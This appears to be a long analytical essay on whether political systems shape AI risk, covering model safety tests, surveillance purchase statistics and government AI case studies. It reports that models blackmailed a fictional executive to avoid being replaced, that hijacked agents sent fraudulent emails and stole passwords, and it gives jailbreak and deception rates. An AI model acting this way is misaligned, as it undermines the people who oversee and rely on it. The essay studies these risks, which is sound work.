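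State media probably influence models most in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, finds that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, the language of the largest non-Han people in Xinjiang. A Uyghur speaker who asks an American model about the mass detentions there might therefore receive an answer shaped by the government responsible for them. Keeping the lead in AI would not protect democracies from this influence, because it depends on who publishes the text, regardless of who builds the model.

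### Resistance to misuse

Weak safeguards make a model easier for criminals and governments to misuse. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. One test concerned hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American ones to follow such instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords.

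CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training. DeepSeek's most secure model then complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%.

The American government was judging a rival's products and was open about its interest in the result. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it proved that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But anyone can download DeepSeek's models and check the figures, and the gap between 94% and 8% is too large to come from how the results were presented.

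CAISI has also published results unfavorable to American companies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found the model cheaper to use than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. It put the model about eight months behind the best American ones in capability, although DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. This second evaluation measured only capability and cost, so CAISI's figures for hijacking and jailbreaks still describe models from 2025.

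Liu and colleagues provide some independent support. They wrote a program that rephrased requests for help with authoritarian politics until a model complied or 64 attempts had failed. It overcame 74.5% of the Chinese models' initial refusals in English. Claude and Gemini resisted much better, although some Chinese models had refused at least as often at first. These preliminary results matter for Forethought's hope that AI will refuse to help with a coup, because a refusal gives little protection if a plotter can get around it by rewording the request.

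It is harder to say whether China's political system causes this weakness. A less capable model may be worse at noticing a trick, and safety methods improve with time. If hijacking became half as likely every eight months in both countries, a model eight months behind would be twice as likely to be hijacked. A 12-fold difference would require a lag of about 29 months, so an eight-month lag would explain only a small part of the gap. But nobody knows the true rate of improvement, and a company eight months behind in capability may be much further behind in safety.

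Money could also matter, since a company that spends less on safety will probably have weaker safeguards under any government. Open release adds danger because users can run the model without the company's filters and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. But OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the American models in CAISI's evaluation, was also open-weight, so openness alone may not explain the difference.

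CAISI's first evaluation also covered just one Chinese company. Even a comparison of several companies can mislead, as Liu and colleagues found when they studied refusals of harmful requests. The gap between the Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points larger for political requests than for non-political ones. But about a quarter of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four would have produced a difference at least that large. The difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

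China's institutions could still contribute to weak safeguards. Pan and Xu cite a report that Chinese regulators' audits concentrated on whether models answered politically sensitive questions acceptably. If so, companies have a stronger reason to work on those answers than to prevent hijacking. Another explanation, from the rivalry view, is that companies trying to catch up with fewer advanced chips do less work on safety. The tests cannot distinguish between these explanations. They do show that DeepSeek's 2025 models were easier to misuse than the best American models, which is a reason for caution about DeepSeek but not evidence of how every company in an authoritarian state will behave.

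### Does censorship teach deception?

Some people worry that training a model to censor could make it more dangerous in other ways. If developers reward a model for giving answers that differ from the information it has, it might get better at concealment in general and later hide aims of its own. The 72 topics that appeared in DeepSeek's reasoning but not in its answers seem to fit this worry.

They are weak evidence for it, however. R1 shows its reasoning to the user, which is hardly concealment, and a separate filter may have changed some of the answers. Open refusals are not lies either, and few people call it deception when American models refuse to explain how to make illegal drugs. The false answer about Liu Xiaobo is more worrying, but it may have come from ignorance, since censorship removes facts from the text used to train Chinese models.

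The few comparisons of deception do not suggest that Chinese models are worse. An online essay about the race between the two countries cites a test of open-weight models in which the Chinese model GLM-5 had the lowest deception rate, 14.5%, while two OpenAI models had rates of about 47% and 59%. It also mentions a hidden-role game in which two American models, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, deceived other players more skilfully than any of the Chinese models. The game measured skill rather than how often models deceived, and a more capable model would probably be better at deception whatever its training. A fairer experiment would be to train one copy of a model to censor politics and another to avoid an equal number of harmless subjects, and see which lied more on unrelated tasks.

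### Blackmail in a simulated company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic tested models from several developers in the same simulations to look for early signs of loss of control. Each model had a goal and access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the person responsible was having an affair.

Most of the models threatened to expose the affair. Fortune (2025) reported these rates of blackmail.

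| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic (US) | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google (US) | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI (US) | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI (US) | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 79% |

The American models' rates differed by up to 16 percentage points, while DeepSeek's rate was only one point below the lowest of them. If each rate came from 100 runs, chance alone could easily move it by eight points either way. Anthropic competes with the other companies, but its own model shared the worst score, so it had little reason to exaggerate the result.

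These rates suggest that developers in both countries had the same problem, possibly because all these models learned from human writing, which contains many stories of threatened people who resort to blackmail. Defenders of the human-nature view could say that the models picked up a human failing that has nothing to do with government. The rates do not predict how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use, because Anthropic designed an extreme scenario that left the model few other ways to reach its goal.

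By 2026 the companies' results had diverged. An independent team tested 22 models from nine developers for blackmail, espionage and a willingness to let a person die. Recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic misbehaved in no more than 1% of runs, even after the researchers told them that no human would review their actions. The team reported that DeepSeek V3.2 misbehaved in 100% of runs of the scenario that involved a death. The American companies seem to have trained this behaviour out of their models, although a model might also behave well because it recognises a well-known test.

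Anthropic (2026) ran new simulations that summer on current models from six developers, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. It also mentioned a warning from outside the laboratory, where an AI agent had published an attack on a programmer who rejected its code. Because the researchers were looking for failures, such simulations are better for finding out what models can do than for measuring how often they do it. They also test single models or small groups over short periods, while the most serious loss of control would involve a system more capable than any of these.

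Democracy does not explain the timing of the 2026 results well. In June 2025 the leading American models blackmailed at least as often as DeepSeek's, although they came from the freer country. They improved within about a year, even though American democracy had just declined sharply on V-Dem's index. The companies' own safety work is a more direct explanation. Defenders of the institutions view can reply that freedom to publish made that work more likely, because Anthropic could announce that its own model had blackmailed someone in a test, and reporters could report the figure to its customers.

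## Statistical comparisons between countries

Researchers have studied what governments do with AI mostly by counting purchases of surveillance technology. Surveillance is better documented than most other uses of AI because police forces sign contracts and companies advertise their sales. These studies use much larger samples than tests of AI models, which compare a few companies in two countries and cannot show how governments use AI.

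### Counting the countries that have the technology

The Carnegie Endowment (2019), an American research institute, published the AI Global Surveillance Index, an early count of governments that used face recognition, networks of city sensors or data-driven policing. Steven Feldstein compiled it from public sources and found such systems in 75 of 176 countries, according to Democracy Digest. Feldstein reported that 51% of advanced democracies and 37% of closed autocracies used them. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies supplied 32.

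The Carnegie report, quoted in *Politics doesn't determine whether a government uses advanced AI surveillance*, concluded that "regime type is a poor predictor" of which countries adopt AI surveillance. The article's headline attributes adoption to defence spending instead. Large, rich countries tend to spend more on both defence and surveillance, so a link between the two may not support the rivalry view.

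These figures give some support to the human-nature view, since they suggest that governments of every kind want to watch people. But the percentages only record whether a country has the technology, so a democracy that tried face recognition at one airport would count the same as China. IPVM, which reports on the video surveillance industry, objected in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* that the index misjudged how much more China used the technology than Western democracies did. IPVM also found serious errors in the lists of suppliers, and Feldstein corrected some of the errors.

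Even a perfect count of the countries that use AI surveillance would be a poor measure of abuse. If 100 advanced democracies and 100 closed autocracies adopted the technology at Feldstein's rates, more of the democracies would have it. But if a tenth of the democracies that had it and four-fifths of the autocracies that had it abused it, about 5 democracies and 30 autocracies would be abusers.

In the next edition, *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, Feldstein (2022) covered 179 countries and warned that the index still did not separate legitimate from illegitimate uses. *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) reported that 97 countries had AI surveillance technology, 52 of which V-Dem classed as democracies. The world has roughly 90 democracies and 90 autocracies, so about 58% of democracies and 50% of autocracies had it.

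Feldstein's newest dataset, *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (2026), covers 2004 to 2024 and scores digital repression separately from a government's capacity to carry it out. A rich democracy could therefore score high on capacity and low on repression. But like Freedom House's scores, a measure of repression partly measures the political system itself. Digital repression also includes methods that need no AI, such as cutting off the internet.

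### Protest and face recognition in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined whether AI and autocracy strengthen each other in a single country, China. The study combined 9,267 news reports of local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 of those contracts with face recognition companies.

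The four economists first found that security agencies bought more face recognition in the three months after their prefecture (a district roughly the size of a large city and its surroundings) had more unrest than usual. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure typically varies, purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations. Purchases had increased only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that officials were reacting to it.

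Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, the economists used the weather. On a day when people are protesting somewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a particular city join in, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. Using only the unrest that weather predicted, the economists found a larger effect of about 0.38. That figure is less reliable because it depends on how their method randomly divides the data. When they repeated the analysis with 100 different random divisions, the median result was 0.24, close to the original 0.20.

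Security agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. Police departments that bought face recognition were hiring fewer officers a year later, and more of their recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a small, early example of the change that worries Forethought, in which rulers need fewer people to enforce their orders.

Beraja and colleagues then tested whether the technology reduced later protest. Simply comparing places would mislead, because officials buy the most face recognition where they expect trouble, so the researchers compared how prefectures responded to weather that tends to bring people out. In a prefecture with an average amount of face recognition, a one-standard-deviation rise in such weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more face recognition, the same weather raised unrest by about 0.69, a reduction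 of a quarter. Where agencies had bought both AI and cameras, the reduction was more than half.

The result for AI alone is fairly weak statistically, and it missed the usual threshold of significance in two of the four versions of the calculation. The result is more believable because AI bought by public hospitals, banks and schools had no clear effect on protest, so the explanation is probably not just that modern, well-run local governments have calmer citizens. Differences in police hiring did not explain the result either. But police who buy face recognition may also detain more organisers, or put more pressure on reporters, which could affect the data on unrest because they come from the news.

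The third step concerned the companies. Within two years of its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. About five of these were for commercial customers. The contracts gave companies income and access to government data, such as street-camera video, which they could use to train other products. These companies were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to begin exporting than companies whose first contract came from a non-security agency in a similar place. Very few of the companies exported, so this is a large difference.

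The three steps form a cycle in which protest leads to government purchases, which weaken protest and pay for better technology that the government can then buy. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI industry. They also point out that American military research has supported commercial inventions such as the internet. Because the study covers only China, it cannot show that a democracy would behave differently after a wave of protests.

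*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, questions whether such systems can give an autocrat reliable knowledge. People who are afraid hide their opinions, so AI trained on what they say and do learns from evasive and censored data. It will flag harmless people and miss real opponents. This is a good objection to software that claims to predict loyalty. It applies less to face recognition, which only has to identify who attended a protest. A government can also deter protest with a system that is often wrong, if people believe they are being watched.

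### Who buys surveillance AI

The same economists later compared buyers in many countries in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025). Feldstein had compiled his first index with one full-time researcher and some volunteers, so the economists started from his sources and then searched the announcements of nearly 3,000 surveillance companies. They found 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250, followed by the United States with 215.

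The study divides the 100 largest economies into two groups, one of mature democracies and the other of weak democracies and autocracies. The average country in each group made the following number of deals.

| Deals per buying country | 48 mature democracies | 52 weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| With all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| With China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| With the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

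Mature democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI in total, which fits Feldstein's first index. Beraja and colleagues nevertheless conclude that weak democracies and autocracies are more likely to import it, by which they mean more likely relative to other advanced technologies, such as robots. After adjustment for the size of the economies and the distance between them, a weak democracy or autocracy was 3.8 percentage points less likely than a mature democracy to buy other advanced technology from a given country. For surveillance AI, the difference was only about half a percentage point. These governments therefore do not buy more surveillance AI than mature democracies do, but they buy more than one would expect from their other purchases.

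The seller makes a larger difference. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a mature democracy, relative to its other advanced exports, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 42 points. American companies showed no tendency in either direction.

Chinese foreign aid did not explain the pattern, and American companies' refusal to sell apparently did not either. Three of the 23 American companies had announced restrictions, the first in 2018, but deals made before then followed a similar though weaker pattern. Chinese companies might offer lower prices, or products better suited to political control, because their government wanted such products first. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024) cites a finding that China produced 56% of the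 world's research on tracking a person from one camera to another. If Chinese demand for political control shaped the technology, China's political system may affect people in other countries.

Weak democracies and autocracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest raised the chance of a purchase that year by 7 to 10 percentage points. Purchases were not unusually high in the years before or after. The economists found no similar increase in purchases from China by mature democracies, or in purchases from the United States by weak democracies and autocracies.

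The contrast between the two groups of buyers is the study's most useful result for the institutions view, because it concerns the same technology from the same country. It shows different behaviour by governments, not just different amounts of money. But mature democracies made fewer than two deals each with China in fourteen years, so a modest reaction to unrest would be hard to detect. They could also have responded by buying from their own companies, which a study of imports would not capture. The definition of unrest is also broad, covering official investigations and public expressions of disapproval as well as riots.

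### What happened in the buying countries

Among 46 weak democracies and autocracies, elections got worse in those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. Beraja and colleagues compared the years around 2006 with those around 2020, using an index that covers whether the opposition can run, whether the media are biased and whether voting is peaceful. Purchases one standard deviation higher were associated with a fall of 0.5 to 0.7 on the index, about as large as the typical difference between countries in this group.

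The economists do not claim that the cameras caused the decline. They found that imports of Chinese arms also rose with unrest, and a president who intends to stay in power may buy surveillance systems, import weapons and harass the opposition as parts of one plan. In that case, elections might have deteriorated just as much without AI.

The decline was about the same size when the AI came from the United States, although that estimate is less certain. If buyers can get what they need from either country, a ban on Chinese surveillance exports would achieve little unless other exporters joined it. In mature democracies, purchases from China during unrest were not associated with any consistent decline.

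Countries that bought an above-average amount of Chinese AI during unrest were also less likely to become full democracies. Only 1 of 21 did, compared with 5 of the other 23. These numbers are small, and if the purchases had no connection with democratisation, there would still be about an 11% chance that no more than one of the six new democracies was a heavy buyer.

### Public attitudes and scores of future risk

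*AI Eyes on the Road* (2025) surveyed people in China, Europe and the United States about traffic cameras. Opinions of ordinary cameras did not differ between regions, but Chinese participants considered AI-powered surveillance more capable, less risky and more acceptable than Europeans and Americans did. In all three regions, participants disliked a version that publicly shamed offenders the most.

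If Chinese participants had simply been afraid to criticise the authorities, they would probably also have praised the ordinary cameras more than other participants did. Their answers may therefore reflect real approval, perhaps because they are used to the technology or have read mostly favourable news about it. If most people approve of surveillance, elections alone might not stop a government from installing it. It can still be harmful, because a minority may have reason to fear it.

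Some researchers have tried to score countries on future risk. The online essay *AI amplified democratic backsliding an exploration* describes an index of how far AI might weaken democracy in each country. The index's designers decided to penalise authoritarian states more heavily than democracies with the same level of AI. The index can help someone decide which countries to watch, but it cannot test whether regime type matters, because its scoring already assumes that it does. The designers took this idea from case studies of individual systems. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) also uses that approach, looking for authoritarian practices under any kind of government.

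### Income, state capacity and the direction of cause

Differences in wealth could explain why Feldstein found AI surveillance in 51% of advanced democracies but only 37% of closed autocracies. Rich countries can afford more cameras, and most mature democracies are rich. Suppose 60% of rich countries and 30% of poor ones had AI surveillance, regardless of their political system. If 70% of advanced democracies and 23% of closed autocracies were rich, this would produce Feldstein's figures. Wealth could also hide a real effect of the political system. If autocracies wanted surveillance more but could afford less of it, the two influences would partly cancel out.

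Beraja and colleagues adjusted for the size of a country's economy, which is not the same as its wealth per person. Denmark and the Philippines have economies of similar size, but the average Dane is many times richer. The main calculations do not adjust for whether a government has the officials it needs to run a complicated system.

The economists compared regime type with 167 other characteristics of the buying countries, and few of the others were as closely linked to purchases of Chinese AI. A large workforce and high energy production were also linked to these purchases. Because the economists examined each characteristic separately, their comparison cannot show how much of the link with regime type would remain after adjusting for all the others.

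AI may also change the political system, as Forethought and von Knebel expect. Inside China, the economists used the weather to deal with this problem. They had no comparable method for the decline of elections abroad, which they measured over the same years as the purchases. A country might have bought less AI surveillance because its reformers were about to win power, and it would then look as though doing without AI had led to democracy.

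Reporting bias also affects these data, because the list of deals and the counts of unrest both depend on what companies and newspapers publish. Mature democracies had more recorded unrest per country than the other group, probably in part because their reporters were freer to cover it. Comparing each country with itself in other years, as the economists did when they studied purchases after unrest, removes much of this bias unless a government censors more news in the years when it faces the most protest.

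### Surveillance and the other risks

These statistics cover misuse by governments, or purchases that could make misuse easier, but not accidents. If a face recognition system sold abroad led police to jail the wrong person, the export study would include the deal but not the error.

These comparisons also cannot be extended to loss of control. Some governments want surveillance in order to stay in power, so the political system unsurprisingly affects how they use it. An AI system might escape its developers' control because they rushed or misunderstood a test, which has little to do with why a president buys surveillance cameras after a protest.

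Better data would not entirely solve this problem, because nearly all frontier developers are in the United States and China. With only two countries, a statistician cannot separate the effect of the political system from those of income, access to chips and the habits of a few companies.

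## Case studies of AI systems used by governments

Counts of purchases show which governments own surveillance technology, but not what happens to the people being watched. A case study can follow one system from the first proposal to its effects. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez studied six systems this way, four from countries that V-Dem classed as democracies and two from autocracies.

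The case studies include Flock Safety's cameras, which read the licence plates of passing cars in the United States, and British police vans that scan faces in the street and compare them with a watchlist. SlimmeCheck was Amsterdam's system for picking out welfare applications that might be fraudulent, and Lavender is an Israeli military system that identifies suspected militants in Gaza. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) combines data about the residents of Xinjiang for the Chinese police. Sfera recognises faces in the Moscow metro, where passengers can use it to pay their fares.

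### Ten stages and six marks

The researchers divided each system's life into ten stages: original idea, public justification, purchase, design, connections to other systems, testing, launch, oversight, built-in safeguards and current state. At each stage they looked for features that make authoritarian practices easier. Under testing, for instance, they asked who had evaluated the system and how well it had performed. They then matched these features to six marks of authoritarianism from political science.

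The researchers found such features under every kind of government, though in different arrangements. They had expected the features to differ strongly between liberal democracies, authoritarian states and states in between.

| Mark | Meaning | Found in democracies | Found in autocracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive capacity | The executive monopolises force and other means of compulsion | Flock, British vans, Lavender | IJOP, Sfera |
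| Erosion of accountability | Oversight weakens or disappears | Flock, British vans, Lavender | Sfera |
| Symbolic safeguards | Checks exist, but nobody really enforces them | Flock, Lavender | None |
| Information control | Rulers monopolise or manipulate information, including through invasive monitoring | None | IJOP, Sfera |
| Anticipatory repression | Officials intimidate or detain people before they act | None | IJOP, Sfera |
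| Boundary control | Officials sort people into categories that cost some groups their rights | SlimmeCheck, Lavender | IJOP |

Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, noticed a pattern among the six systems that fits the institutions view. Information control and anticipatory repression appear only in the Chinese and Russian systems, while symbolic safeguards appear only in the American and Israeli ones. A government that faces no strong courts or opposition may have less need to pretend that someone is checking it. But six systems is a very small sample. If a feature appeared in two of the six at random, there would be a 1 in 15 chance that those two were the Chinese and Russian ones.

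The marks also depend on the researchers' judgement. Their definition of information control includes invasive monitoring, yet they did not give that mark to Flock, whose cameras scan licence plates billions of times a month. They did not mark IJOP for eroding accountability, perhaps because the Xinjiang police already had so little. The missing mark does not show that those police answer to the public more than London's do.

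### Flock and the Xinjiang platform

Flock sells to police forces, businesses and homeowners' associations, and each customer owns the data from its own cameras. Police can search far beyond their own area, and the system connects to a national crime database run by the FBI. According to Sania and colleagues, national police databases are often out of date, so officers could stop an innocent driver because of an old record. Some states restrict what their police may share with federal agencies, but those agencies have still obtained the data through informal arrangements. Officers must record a reason for each search, but investigators found that many gave reasons too vague for an auditor to check. Because the network has so many owners and users, responsibility is hard to assign when something goes wrong.

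IJOP is far more centralised. The Xinjiang police built it after deadly violence in the region. It draws on medical and biometric records, utility use, locations, digital communications and records of second-hand cars. Officials can add reports about religious behaviour, such as donating to a mosque. Some of the cameras that supply the platform run software designed to recognise Uyghurs.

The technology that collects this information is advanced, but investigators found that the platform uses simple fixed rules to decide whom the police should detain. Mass detention did not depend on highly capable AI. Better technology would not necessarily have reduced the harm, because more accurate cameras would not protect people whom the rules treat as suspicious because of their religion.

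Outsiders know more about IJOP's technical design than about Flock's, although China is much less open than the United States. Human Rights Watch, an international campaign group, reverse-engineered an app that the Xinjiang police used and published its findings. Flock, as a private company, can keep its design secret. However, there is less public information about oversight and safeguards for IJOP, Sfera and Lavender than for the other three systems.

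### Why shared features do not show equal harm

Sania and her co-authors listed "widespread data integration" as a feature of both Flock and IJOP. In America this feature helps police find cars and lets some officers spy on people they know. In Xinjiang it helped police detain large numbers of people because of their ethnicity and religion. The study records whether a system has a feature, but doesn't compare how many people the feature affects or how badly.

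The researchers were also likely to find common features because they included only systems for surveillance, predictive policing or information control. Such systems nearly always collect a lot of data and give officials power over people, whoever governs. A fairer test of how common these features are would start from a list of all the AI systems each government uses, including routine ones that schedule road repairs.

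The cases also needed enough public information in English, which favours systems that reporters or auditors have already exposed. If an authoritarian government secretly runs a worse system, the sample could not have included it. The sample has no military targeting system from an autocracy to compare with Lavender.

Another limit of the study, more important for the institutions view, is that Sania and her co-authors looked for features that make abuse easier and left the features that prevent it for later research. They did not set out to measure how much courts, councils and newspapers reduced the harm, which is where defenders of the institutions view expect political systems to differ most. The study is therefore good evidence that authoritarian practices occur in democracies, but it gives very little support to the stronger claim that the political system makes no difference.

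### What became of the six systems

By the end of 2026 the systems had fared very differently.

| System | Who challenged or exposed it | What happened | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock | Residents, reporters, city councils, state officials | About 300 governments left in 2026, but most stayed | Nearly 300 documented cases of misuse or error with plate readers |
| British vans | A man whom police wrongly stopped, campaigners, judges | Police narrowed the watchlists, and use is growing | A few known wrongful stops |
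| SlimmeCheck | Auditors and city officials | Amsterdam abandoned it | Wrong flags during testing, with no published total |
| Lavender | Reporters, international critics | Reportedly out of use, but unconfirmed | Deaths, with no reliable count |
| IJOP | Foreign researchers and reporters | Still expanding in the latest accounts | Mass detention |
| Sfera | Human rights monitors | Still expanding in the latest accounts | 141 Moscow residents detained over protests by 2022 |

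Flock changed most after the study. Sania and her co-authors gathered most of their sources in July and August 2025. They described a network that was still growing and would be hard to dismantle because no one was in charge of it. In August 2026, Flock still had more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities, according to Engadget's *Flock cuts over a quarter of its workforce*. But about 300 local and state governments cancelled their contracts or declined to renew them during the year, and in December the company announced it would cut 28% of its staff.

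Public records laws contributed a lot to the backlash. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *What to know about Flock Safety* (2026) describes what a resident of Dunwoody, Georgia, learned by requesting documents. Flock's sales staff had accessed private cameras at a Jewish community centre, including one in a gymnastics area where children practised, apparently to demonstrate the product to potential customers. The city was also sharing its licence plate data with more than 1,800 other agencies, fewer than 500 of which shared theirs in return. The council still voted unanimously to renew the contract, but the mayor had the terms rewritten and the city greatly reduced the sharing.

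The councils of San Diego and Santa Ana went further, voting on consecutive days in November to end their Flock contracts, with no votes against, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Ana suspends its Flock license plate reader camera system* (2026). Conservative areas also acted against the cameras. The governor of Texas paused state funding for them in September, and FOX 7 Austin's *Midland becomes latest Texas city to end Flock camera contract* reports that Midland voted unanimously to remove 71 cameras.

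Flock's cameras wrongly flagged Joel Feder, a motoring journalist, and four police cars boxed him in. The mistake led the city of Plymouth to drop the company three months later (Feder, 2026, *My City Just Banned Flock After I Was Wrongfully Stopped*). Feder could write about the error for a national audience, which few victims of such errors can do. A month after the cancellation, Flock still would not say when it would collect its equipment, so the police chief unplugged the cameras (Feder, 2026, *My City Canceled Flock's Contract*).

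These votes show that elected councils can stop a surveillance system, but such votes are still the exception. If roughly 6,000 communities had Flock cameras and 300 governments left, about one in twenty left. At least 30 cities around Kansas City had bought the cameras, starting in 2021, and only four had suspended or ended their contracts, according to KCUR's *More than 2 dozen Kansas City-area cities bought Flock cameras. Here's where* (2026). Los Angeles police cited privacy when they declined to renew with Flock, then prepared to install hundreds of plate readers from a competitor. State laws also vary. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras And Their Contracts Can (And Do) Have State-Specific Provisions* counts 27 states with statutes on plate readers, and deadlines for deleting ordinary data range from 21 days in Virginia to 180 in Nebraska.

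Many councils keep the cameras because they are useful. In Santa Ana they helped with 55 cases in six months, including 18 involving stolen vehicles and 6 involving firearms. A city that gives them up will probably solve fewer such crimes, and its voters may reasonably disagree about whether the privacy is worth more unsolved cases.

The most common abuse of plate readers supports the human-nature view. Experts told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it usually involves an officer tracking someone they know. The Institute for Justice, an American civil rights law firm, has identified at least 20 cases of officers using the readers to stalk partners, former partners or people they were attracted to. No government ordered this, and police officers in Moscow and Xinjiang presumably feel jealousy too. In most of the American cases, the department learned of the stalking from the victim rather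 than from its own checks, so there are probably many more. Flock has since added a tool that alerts departments to unusual searches, and its reviews have led to several arrests. An audit in Atlanta flagged about 79 of 115,578 searches for review, but an officer who enters a plausible reason may still escape notice.

British courts have addressed face recognition more than Parliament has. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that police in South Wales were using it unlawfully because their policy left officers too much discretion. In February 2024 London's Metropolitan Police stopped Shaun Thompson, who had just finished a shift with a charity that steers teenagers away from knife crime. The system had matched him to a man wanted for a serious assault. Ball (2026), in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*, explains that the man was Thompson's brother and that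 Thompson was the victim of the assault. Officers held Thompson for about half an hour and tried to take his fingerprints.

Thompson and the director of Big Brother Watch, a privacy group, took the police to court. They lost in April 2026, when the High Court found that London's policy, unlike the earlier Welsh one, set clear limits on where officers could use the cameras, according to Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*. Thompson plans to appeal. Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn’t over* reports that the lawsuit had already led the police to pay Thompson a settlement and rewrite their policy in September 2024, so that officers could no longer put people on a watchlist merely as victims or as associates of someone else on it.

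Police use of the cameras has grown. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* reports that, according to the police, they scanned more than 3 million faces in London in 2025 with 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. Big Brother Watch puts the number of scans at 4.2 million. During a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, police made 173 arrests while more than 470,000 people walked past, or about one arrest for every 2,700 people. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that similar cameras will go up in the West End. The government has promised Parliament a legal framework, but IBTimes UK's *Met Police Pushes Ahead With Facial Recognition Rollout* (2026) reports that the expansion is going ahead without one. London's police commissioner says about 80% of Londoners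 approve. If that is right, elections are unlikely to slow the expansion.

SlimmeCheck is the clearest example of democratic correction working. Amsterdam tested the system before using it widely and found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch citizens or who had a non-Western nationality. After several audits the city abandoned it, citing evidence that it performed worse than the existing procedure. That evidence made the decision fairly easy, and the city's principles would have faced a harder test if the software had caught more fraud than the existing procedure while still treating foreigners unfairly.

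Lavender is the hardest of the six cases to reconcile with the expectation that democracies use AI more safely. Sania and colleagues consider it the only one that directly enables killing. The reporting they cite gives it an error rate of 10%, so about 100 of every 1,000 people it identified as militants would have been misidentified. Frequently changing phones or moving house could count against a person, although people in a war do both. The Israeli army said that analysts check each target against its rules and international law, but reporters found that some spent only 20 seconds confirming that the target was a man.

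Israel's elections and courts offered these people little protection. Residents of Gaza do not vote in Israel, so they could not exert the electoral pressure that Sen described. An Israeli magazine did publish the story in April 2024, during the war. Reporters in an authoritarian state would have faced far more danger for doing so. The army may have stopped using the system, but the researchers attribute any such change partly to pressure from abroad.

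Moscow's officials presented Sfera as a convenient way to pay on the metro. The police used it to find people who had joined protests, and many former protesters reported that officers detained them before major holidays, when no protest had begun. A 2022 Russian law restricts the use of biometric data but exempts the police and intelligence services, so even a willing judge had little to enforce.

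Counts of documented cases, nearly 300 for Flock and 141 for Sfera, are a poor guide to which system is worse. The American count covers plate readers from several companies across the whole country, and it includes both spying on former partners and accidental misreadings, such as a letter O read as a zero. The Russian count covers only people detained for protesting in one city. Reporting bias also lowers the Russian count, because people who collect such cases there risk arrest.

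### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Governments buy much of their AI from private companies, which can sometimes refuse to supply it for a particular purpose. Anthropic signed a contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025. Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* describes their later dispute over its terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose, which could include a great deal of surveillance if Amodei is right about how much the constitution permits.

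In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and in early March the department formally designated it a "supply chain risk". The government normally reserves this label for companies linked to foreign adversaries. Military contractors then had to certify that they did not use Claude in their military work.

Anthropic had to bring two cases because the government had relied on two different laws, and it got opposite results. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation". In the judge's view, the government had punished the company for its public statements about how officials should use AI, which the Constitution protects.

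The other case went to a federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in the spring to suspend the designation while it considered the matter. It reasoned that Anthropic stood to lose mainly money, while the department was buying equipment during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it refused tasks the contract allowed. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, not why. Trump had nominated both judges in the majority, and an earlier Republican president had nominated the dissenter.

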